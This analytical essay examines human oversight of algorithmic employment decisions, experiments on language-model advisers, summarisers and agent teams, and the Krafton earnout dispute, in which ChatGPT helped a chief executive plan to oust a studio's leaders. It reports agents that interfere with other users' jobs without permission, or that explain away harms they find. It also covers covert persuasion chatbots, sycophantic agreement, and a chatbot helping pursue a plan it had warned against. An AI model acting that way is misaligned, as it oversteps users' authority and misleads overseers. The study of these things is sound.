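In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review the software's output and look at other evidence, such as personnel files or a supervisor's assessment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting that its restrictions and notice requirements were too broad.

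The state's privacy agency has written its own rules, which apply to employers' existing systems from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on matters such as hiring, pay and dismissal. Technology falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than the word "solely", but an employer could still meet it on paper with a reviewer who almost never disagrees.

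### Whether reviewers correct the software

All of these rules assume that a competent person who looks at a recommendation will catch its mistakes. The legal scholar Ben Green challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies on the use of algorithms by governments. Green argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe and shifting blame from the agencies and vendors that chose the systems to the frontline workers who used them.

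Green's evidence came from older kinds of software, but newer experiments have had similar results. The Joint Research Centre's *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. Some apparent automation bias may therefore come from reviewers guessing what their employer wants.

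In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant.

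This is a problem for a law that relies on reviewers to catch discrimination, because the participants had shown no such preference on their own. But they were in an online study and would never meet the applicants. An employer who has to work with the new hire has more reason to look closely.

Some evidence suggests that human review can correct many mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third of whom said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These reviews came after workers had lost access to the app and, in many cases, presumably complained. A complaint gives a reviewer information that the software's recommendation alone doesn't.

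### Training, time and the power to refuse

Employers could respond to Green by improving oversight, but training, the cheapest improvement, may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI. All the doctors could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for one group the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of them. That group scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

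Review time is easier to calculate. A reviewer who gets 60 flagged workers in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to call a worker and check the records, even a well-trained reviewer can do this for at most 24 of them and has to approve the other 36 without it. A regulator could learn a lot from the number of cases per reviewer, which employers already know and can't easily misrepresent.

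Reviewers also need to be able to refuse a recommendation without suffering for it. The Platform Work Directive bans punishing them, which should help against open retaliation, but a manager can still assign them fewer shifts or write them a lukewarm appraisal.

### Auditing the reviewers

An employer can measure whether any of this works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists, has taken a course and has a reject button, and Uber's two-person review might well have passed one.

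Override rates are a better start, and they are close to what the Amsterdam court looked for in vain. But they are easy to misread. Let q be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong. A reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation with probability d and a right one with probability f. If rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong one to a right decision, the share of wrong decisions after review is

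q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f.

Review reduces mistakes only if qd, the mistakes it corrects, is greater than (1 − q)f, the mistakes it adds. Good software makes this harder, because there are few mistakes to find and many correct recommendations to spoil. In this invented example, the software is wrong 5% of the time:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (d) | 60% | 20% |
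| Right recommendations rejected (f) | 2% | 4.1% |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 3.9% | 7.9% |

Both reviewers reject 4.9% of recommendations, so an audit of override rates couldn't distinguish them. But one cuts the share of wrong decisions from 5% to 3.9%, and the other raises it to 7.9%. A rate close to zero is more informative because it shows that the reviewer changes almost nothing, though it doesn't show whether anything needed changing.

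An employer can tell the two reviewers apart by mixing in test cases with known answers. Some of these need wrong recommendations and others correct ones, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted mistakes, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to separate the careful reviewer from the careless one.

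This would also meet part of Green's proposal. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wanted them to show that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then submit that evidence for public review. A private employer has less reason to publish the results, especially if they show that its reviewers miss most mistakes. Regulators may have to ask for the results, since a driver who has lost an account can't run such a test from outside the company.

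## Experiments on language models as advisers and summarisers

An employer can test an adviser as well as the people who review its advice. Researchers have tested language models by giving them business dilemmas, long documents and shared tasks. These models differ from Zara's pricing software or naviHealth's forecasts because an outside vendor has trained them to favour some answers over others before the firm configures them.

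Park distinguishes three levels of control over a language model used in a firm. The vendor trains it towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. The firm writes standing instructions and decides where the model fits into people's work. The user asks the questions and judges the answers. Firms and users can change what the model recommends, but only within limits set by the vendor's training. Park calls the recommendations within those limits the "behavioural feasible set".

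### Twenty business dilemmas

To see how narrow the limits are, Park wrote 20 dilemmas about safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and harm to outsiders. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or stop until it finds the source. Every dilemma has a cautious option, which alignment training should favour, and another that serves a legitimate business aim.

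Park gave each model each dilemma 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, imminent bankruptcy, and competition from rivals. A reversal meant that a model chose the cautious option at least half the time without pressure but less than half the time with it.

Two of the models were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The others were two versions of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1, one before and one after the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Park dropped Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas.

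| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama before extra training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after extra training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The Llama comparison is the best evidence that the extra training causes the rigidity, because both versions share the same underlying model. But the version without that training chose almost at random. Even in the ten dilemmas where it favoured caution, it chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average, so a small push in any direction could change its choice. Its 67% may therefore reflect the lack of a stable preference rather than advice that took the circumstances into account. The extra training also taught the model to follow instructions, so we can't attribute the whole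 change to the vendor's values.

Reversals also depended on the subject of the dilemma. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. GPT reversed in seven of the nine cases about harm to outsiders, and Claude reversed in one.

### How far a recommendation has to move

Park also worked out the smallest change that would flip a recommendation. Suppose a model picks its default option with probability p. To reverse, that probability has to fall to just below one half. Park measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With two options, the minimum is

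½ ln(½ ÷ p) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − p)) = ½ ln(1 ÷ 4p(1 − p)).

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. An auditor who sees only the model's answers might want to know whether somebody has changed the model from its default to an even split. To give a sense of scale, the last column shows the factor by which each answer raises the odds of a change, as a geometric average.

| How often the model picks its default | Smallest change that flips it | Evidence per answer |
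| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.51 nats | 1.7 times |
| 99% | 1.61 nats | 5 times |
| 99.9% | 2.76 nats | 16 times |

A model that gives the same advice 99.9% of the time is more than five times as far from changing its advice as one that gives the same advice 90% of the time, though a manager would barely notice the difference.

The trained Llama model behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Two of the four dilemmas with a threshold below 0.3 nats reversed under at least one pressure, while none of the nine with a threshold above 1 nat did.

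The threshold measures how far a recommendation has to move before it reverses, but not how far a firm's instructions can move it. GPT and Claude both chose caution in all 50 unpressured runs of every dilemma, so Park could establish only that both thresholds were at least 0.66 nats. Under pressure, GPT reversed 15 times and Claude once. Fifty identical answers can't reliably distinguish a model that picks its default 95% of the time from one that picks it 99.9% of the time, so a firm still has to test its own instructions.

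Three short, simple prompts are weak evidence for Park's conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem. A real firm could give the model its written policy, its lawyers' advice and five years of contamination records, and the study doesn't show how the model would respond to these.

### Whose interests come first

In a second test, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the extra training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

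The training left the rankings about as uneven as before. Park turned the rankings into weights and added up how far each group's weight was from an equal share. The total was 0.316 before training and 0.300 after. A firm that buys a trained model therefore gets somebody's order of priorities, which may not be the firm's own.

This bias looks much easier to correct than a fixed recommendation, though. By Park's formula, moving from 0.300 to equal weights takes a minimum change of ½ × 0.3², or 0.045 nats, less than a tenth of what it takes to flip a recommendation the model gives 90% of the time. The actual change may be larger, and Park measured the rankings without testing whether an instruction could change them. A firm that wants shareholders ranked first should probably start by instructing the model to do so.

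### When a firm should want a stubborn adviser

Some of this rigidity is desirable, because none of the three pressures included new information about the contaminated food. A safety officer who recommended stopping production and then changed their mind because profits were down would be doing the job badly. By that standard, Claude's single reversal in 60 is a good result.

Park accepts that vendors have reasons for tight limits, but points out that they can also rule out legitimate advice. For example, the law may require a firm to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria that its model won't endorse because it was trained against discrimination. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the vendor fixes part of the congruence between adviser and firm. That part may be high for food safety and low for the medical case, and the firm can't renegotiate it in either case.

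The firm can change vendor. The gap between GPT and Claude suggests that this sometimes matters, but without pressure both recommended caution every time, so the firm would ordinarily have received the same advice from either. The firm can also run an open model on its own computers and train it further, an option Park did not study. This moves control over later changes from the vendor to whoever in the firm does the training.

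Vendors also update their models, so Park advises firms to repeat such tests after each update. A more speculative worry is that firms will hand over the decisions their managers argue about most, because the argument ends once a model rules out some options. Managers would then get less practice at settling such arguments themselves, and the firm would find it harder to leave its vendor.

### What summaries leave out

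Park's models were given the whole dilemma, but a manager who reads an AI summary has only what the model kept. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that turned a claim about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, the past tense into the present, or a finding into a recommendation.

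The odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. When full articles were summarised, the odds were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries had drawn a broad conclusion, about 76% of the models' summaries would have done so, which is nearly twice the share.

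The measure is also strict. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts against a model, though many readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. But in a firm, a similar change can be expensive, because "late deliveries fell at two depots in March" and "late deliveries are falling" support different decisions about a supplier.

Llama 3.3 raised the share of texts with a broad conclusion by up to 73 percentage points, while the Claude models raised it by at most 20. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request. Turning off most of the randomness in a model's output cut the odds by 76%, but people who use an ordinary chat window usually can't change that setting.

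Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used newer models in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* to test whether summarising a document changes the decision based on it. They took 597 quarterly filings and earnings calls from large American companies and had GPT-5.4 mini cut each to roughly 4% of its length. Two other models then judged, from either the full text or the summary, whether the company's outlook was good, neutral or bad.

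| Judgements that differed from the first reading of the full text | Filings | Earnings calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Reading a plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Reading a summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Reading the better of two such summaries, after a check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. Hill called this loss qualification attrition. When Lee and colleagues put the missing qualifications back, 37% of the changed judgements returned to the original, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. The lost qualifications therefore explain only part of the change in judgements.

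The readers in this experiment were small models. A manager who knows the industry might do better by noticing that a figure needs a comparison, or might skim and do worse. Still, the third row of the table is encouraging because the firm can get that improvement by changing its instructions. Those instructions may have worked, where Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy failed, because they specified what to keep.

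### Slant, and checks that miss it

Lee and colleagues also found that some models made companies look better than the full text did, while others made them look worse. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that three models tended to present results favourably when summarising clinical trials, and that their most common failing was making unsupported claims. A firm that changes vendor to save money could therefore change the tone of the reports its managers read without anyone deciding to.

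Managers can't find an omission by rereading the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions are the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records, and describes software that looks for them. The software learned from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, and it flags missing sentences that a clinician would probably have included. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

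A firm could train a similar checker on old management reports, but the checker would learn what people habitually left out as well as what they included. If division heads never reported late projects before June, it would not flag a summary from before June that left them out.

A language model used to judge another model's summaries can miss important omissions. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a small model that approved a summary of a court ruling. The summary correctly reported that a mortgage contract was void, but left out the evidence for this and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. An executive who reads only conclusions might also accept such a summary.

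*OSynth* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand meetings, found that speech recognition errors were mostly in names, numbers, dates and technical terms, the details that determine who has promised what by when. Giving the system voice samples from the speakers, along with documents such as member lists, emails and agendas, helped most with names and similar terms. AI judges understated the improvement, apparently because they give too little weight to factual precision.

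Errors can also build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the best models they tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were rare and severe, so someone who spot-checks three edits may find no mistakes. A budget that a firm has updated and checked this way for a year could therefore contain a serious mistake.

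### Advisers that agree with the user

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) cites research showing that language models often mirror users' beliefs or affirm them too much. This can harden people's convictions and make them less willing to take responsibility. A likely cause is that vendors train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like agreement. A subordinate, by contrast, may tell the boss what the boss wants to hear because the boss decides on promotions.

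Flattery does damage because the manager treats the adviser's agreement as evidence. In an invented example, a manager is right about suppliers 70% of the time, and an adviser who forms an independent view is right 80% of the time. When the two agree, they are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the adviser instead repeats the manager's opinion in half of all cases. They then agree in 81% of cases instead of 62%, but are right in only about 78% of the cases where they agree. A manager who doesn't know about the flattery will still expect 90%, and will also think the adviser is getting better because they agree more often.

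This is another reason to value a model that keeps its advice when a user mentions shareholders, as in Park's experiment. A model that drops its advice then may also drop it when the user mentions a preference, though Park didn't test that. A firm can test this by giving a model the same supplier records twice, once with a note that the manager wants to renew the contract and once with a note that the manager wants to end it. If the recommendation changes to match the note, it is weak evidence about the supplier. Managers can also keep their opinion out of the question, which is easier with software than with a long-serving deputy, who probably knows their opinion already.

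### Hidden and open persuasion

Another danger would be a system that covertly argues against its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested such a system on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

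Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is very persuasive in studies but that its effects haven't shown up outside them.

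This result is more reassuring for a manager who has other ways of learning the facts than for one who depends on the system. People who have a view on economic policy have usually formed it over years of news, conversation and experience, but the manager with the two-page supplier summary may have no view before reading it. The manager also reads every briefing as part of the job, while the participants met the hidden arguments only when the topic came up.

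The system can influence a manager without arguing, by leaving out facts. If it omits the complaints about late deliveries, the manager has no reason to object to renewing the contract. The experiment measured how well covert arguments change an existing opinion, so it provides little evidence about how selecting facts shapes a new one. But managers tend to learn such facts eventually from other sources. If a supplier keeps delivering late, someone in the warehouse may call the manager about it. Voters rarely get such clear feedback on an economic policy. The experiment didn't include managers who relied on the chatbot for their facts, so how these differences balance out is a guess.

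Most AI advisers make their recommendations openly, so the 21-point result may be the more relevant one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mainly because it produced more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. In a firm, an AI system with access to every record can produce far more supporting detail than a manager has time to check.

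People may also question an AI less than they would a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them were talking to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. A manager may argue harder about a supplier contract, because more is at stake.

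Models can also be persuasive when they are wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could both raise and lower belief, and participants rated the model that misled them as more informative. An instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the misleading arguments, and later corrections reversed their effect. Such an instruction is therefore worth including, even though it did not improve Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries, where the problem was overstatement rather than invention.

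*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that only 36–42% of the change in opinion remained a month later. This loss matters a great deal for an election, but less for a manager who signs a three-year contract two hours after reading a recommendation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found large effects on behaviour too, but the conversations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. An experiment on managers should therefore record their decisions as well as their opinions.

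### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Firms also use teams of AI agents, which are language models that can run software and carry out tasks. A team can settle an important question without any agent or person having considered it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked both single agents and teams to build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patient records in the test set were sepsis cases. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, and even with everyone else sent home at $500, the average comes to $1,445.

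A single agent had to face this trade-off. In the teams, a project manager agent split the work into eight parts, one for each coding agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did, a difference of 16 or 17 patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two weaker ones.

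Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to find that it missed patients. When they did, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The average gap across the five models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

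Each agent did what it was told. This is usually good practice for software agents, since one that rewrites others' work unasked can do a lot of damage. But the project manager divided the work without assigning anyone to decide how to trade cost against missed patients, and the program still implemented one such trade-off.

The researchers tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
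| --- | --- |
| Group chat | 13 points |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One agent responsible for safety, with power to change any file | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |

For comparison, a single agent caught 24 points more than the ordinary team. The gains are averages across models, and only the combination of a lead and a document worked reliably. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible. Unlike the lead, the document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious.

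On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap on this task. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job. All the models came from Anthropic, so other vendors' teams may differ.

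The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, and for sepsis most people would agree. But every extra patient the program treated also raised the cost, and in an ordinary business decision a firm might prefer the cheaper result. The stronger objection to the teams is that they produced the cheaper result without anyone choosing it, and a manager who saw only the finished program wouldn't know there had been a choice to make.

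### Agents that work for different people

Colleagues in a firm often want different things, and each may soon have an agent to pursue them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the teams achieved 30% of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

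Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a firm that looked only at total output might reward it, even though the affected users would object.

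Better communication didn't always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients whose details arrived over several calls. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of these cases and the coordinator in 85%. But in 80% of the teams' failures, some agent had all the facts by the end. Many agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic's cases from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

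A single coordinator usually performed better than an uninstructed team, but it also receives everyone's requests and decides between them. The manager in Pettigrew's study steered his board from the same position. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues found an alternative, which was to add a lead agent that directed the others while each user kept their own agent. Teams with a lead did better at every size, and when the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. Someone still has to tell the lead which jobs are valuable, and that person decides whose work waits when the budget runs short.

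## Krafton: a chief executive follows a chatbot's plan

Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean video game company Krafton, asked ChatGPT how the company could avoid paying up to $250 million. The stakes were much higher than in the persuasion experiments, whose participants had little to lose by taking a chatbot's advice. The dispute went to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many American business cases. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) ruled against Krafton in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* on 16 March 2026. The opinion quotes the company's internal messages and part of ChatGPT's plan.

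### A contract that made success expensive

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million immediately and promised up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if the studio earned enough over the next few years.

The earnout depended on revenue in the studio's best four consecutive quarters. Once that revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton owed $3.12 for every further dollar, so it would owe the full $250 million at about $150 million in revenue. If a hit game came out after the earnout period, Krafton would get the revenue and owe nothing extra.

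The sellers therefore needed control of the release date. Krafton owned the whole studio, but the contract left "operational control" with the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill. This included the formal authority to launch a game. The three would keep this control as long as any of them still worked there, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, such as an intentional act of dishonesty.

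### From a forecast to three dismissals

By spring 2025 the studio was planning to release *Subnautica 2* in August as an "early access" game, which people can buy and comment on before it is finished. In May, Krafton's finance team forecast that a successful launch would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Kim, who had led the purchase, feared that paying so much would make him look like a "pushover".

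Some Krafton executives said at a review in late May that the game wasn't ready, but Krafton's creative director favoured releasing it that year. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay.

Kim began to consider dismissing the studio's leaders. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed them for cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and got a similar answer, that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Maria Park about the contract, and she sent him the clause on operational control.

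That clause suggests why dismissals could still help Krafton. They would not cancel the earnout, but if the dismissals of all three leaders were valid, the leaders would lose control of the launch. Krafton could then delay the game until the earnout period was over. The opinion doesn't record when Kim worked this out, or whether anyone explained it to him.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the two sides couldn't agree. It produced a "no-deal" strategy, which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month, and matched three of them to particular steps:

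| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
| --- | --- |
| Keep telling people that quality and fans' trust come first | Posted a message on the studio's websites saying it had asked the founders to lead the game again, and falsely claiming that they were considering it |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the main online shop for its PC games |
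| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their old roles, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work |

The plan also recommended retention packages for important staff and a mix of pressure and incentives to encourage moderates at the studio to seek a compromise.

Without access to Steam, the studio couldn't launch the game, whatever the contract said. Krafton gained real authority over the launch by controlling an account rather than information.

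The lockout forced Gill to negotiate. When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on 27 June that it might be easier to "just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton sent dismissal letters to all three leaders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

### Krafton's defence and the ruling

A representative of the studio's former shareholders sued nine days later. Krafton first told the court that the unprepared release had left it no choice. By the trial in November, it had dropped this argument and instead claimed that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement while Gill covered for them, and that all three had copied large amounts of company data.

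Krafton had some of its facts right. Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on a *Subnautica* film and no longer making games. He and McGuire had downloaded more than 170,000 files between them. But the founders had been open about their smaller roles, and Krafton had accepted them. The judge thought the downloads were wrong but accepted that the three had feared a takeover and wanted to protect the studio's work. They returned the company's files. Krafton could not prove that they had set out to deceive it, as the contract required.

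The court put Gill back in charge of the studio and its launches, and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. It did not reinstate the founders, because one leader was enough to preserve the studio's control. Krafton could still choose the studio's board but could not use it to block the game. The judge also extended the earnout deadline to 15 September 2026, adding the 258 days Gill had been out of the job. The sellers have the option to extend it by another six months.

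The ruling left damages to a second phase of the case. Meanwhile, the two sides kept fighting over the launch (Parreno, 2026, *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*). The game came out in May 2026 and sold 4 million copies in five days (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Carcasole, in *Krafton will have to pay 250 million bonus to Subnautica 2 dev*, cites a Korean newspaper report that Krafton had agreed to pay the full $250 million.

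The two sides settled on 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the dismissals. Zwiezen (2026), in *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled*, reports that all the studio's current employees will receive bonuses in three annual instalments. Previously, only those who worked there when Krafton bought the studio were eligible. Gill left, and the companies are looking for an outsider to replace him.

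Krafton announced that the plaintiffs had withdrawn the lawsuit by agreement but did not disclose the terms. In a statement quoted in *不想發2.5億獎金 遊戲執行長聽ChatGPT裁員...奪權大戰落幕* (楊, 2026), it called the settlement mutual and said both sides now wanted to help the studio finish the game. The court therefore never ruled on damages, and none of these reports mentions an appeal.

### Did ChatGPT decide?

News coverage has tended to overstate ChatGPT's role. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, says that ChatGPT told Krafton to oust Gill. But the opinion quotes no such advice, and Kim was already considering dismissals before he asked ChatGPT. Gioino also writes that Kim went to ChatGPT instead of his lawyers, but Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department by the end of May.

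As in the Amazon case, one test is whose change of mind would have changed the outcome. If Kim had decided to pay, Project X would have had no purpose. If ChatGPT had refused to help, Kim would still have had the forecast, the contract and a head of strategy willing to plan a takeover. Yoon circulated his own plan on 4 June, including a draft announcement that suggested the game would be late and that the founders had not been involved in it. The idea of appealing to the fans may therefore have come from Yoon, Kim or ChatGPT.

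Kim also didn't depend on ChatGPT for his facts, unlike the manager who reads only a two-page summary about a supplier. The finance team had told him what the earnout might cost. Maria Park had told him that dismissals probably wouldn't cancel it, and that the game was not in such bad shape. ChatGPT at first gave him the same answer as Park about the earnout, but he kept looking for a way around it.

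ChatGPT is known to have suggested a task force, listed options and organised them into a plan, and supplied wording. Kim also suggested having it draft the message to fans. A consultant could have done the same work, but would have taken longer and might have asked awkward questions. ChatGPT had warned Kim that his aim was difficult to achieve, but then helped him pursue it.

It's hard to say how much Kim had to push for this, because he deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, as he admitted at trial. They included the conversation in which ChatGPT gave its first answer. That answer is known only because he repeated it to Maria Park on Slack, the company's messaging service. In the court's translation, he wrote that ChatGPT now "starts to answer" that cancelling would be difficult. This could mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, which would fit language models' tendency to agree with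 their users. It could also just be a clumsy translation.

The case also shows a problem with measuring congruence, or how well an adviser's interests match those of the person it advises. An AI adviser can have high congruence with the executive who uses it but low congruence with the firm. ChatGPT seems to have served Kim's aim quite faithfully. But Kim was working for Krafton's shareholders, and he had a personal reason to avoid the embarrassment of a bad deal. The shareholders had an interest in saving $191.8 million if Krafton could do so legally. They had much less interest in a plan that led to a lawsuit and lost the company several months of the game's sales and its control over the launch.

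### Employees who might have refused

Employees still did nearly all the work. Krafton's lawyers wrote the letter to the founders, other staff published the message, and someone had to lock the studio out of Steam. Any of them could have objected, and a chief executive usually needs several people to cooperate in order to carry out a bad plan.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a plan needs four employees, and each has an independent 20% chance of stopping it by refusing. The plan has about a 41% chance of going ahead. If a chatbot that never refuses takes over one of the jobs, the chance rises to about 51%. If it takes over three, the chance rises to 80%.

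One refusal usually has less effect in practice, because a chief executive can ask somebody else. At Krafton, ChatGPT replaced perhaps one planner, and there is no sign in the opinion that any of the employees who carried out the plan refused. A system that could also change the Steam permissions and publish the message would have replaced more of the people who might have refused.

Employees expressed doubts. Maria Park warned Kim more than once, but she could only advise him. Oliveira eventually told Gill through LinkedIn that Kim did not intend to give back control of Steam. This helped Gill, but it didn't get the account back. Krafton's directors had a duty to oversee the company and more power than Park or Oliveira, but it is unclear from the opinion whether they knew about ChatGPT's plan.

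A firm could give such warnings more force by requiring its general counsel to approve any dismissal that might affect a large payment, and by letting the general counsel take a disagreement straight to the board. This would not have helped if Krafton's lawyers had approved the plan, and they did write some of the letters. But Kim couldn't simply have ignored their answer.

### AI conversations as evidence

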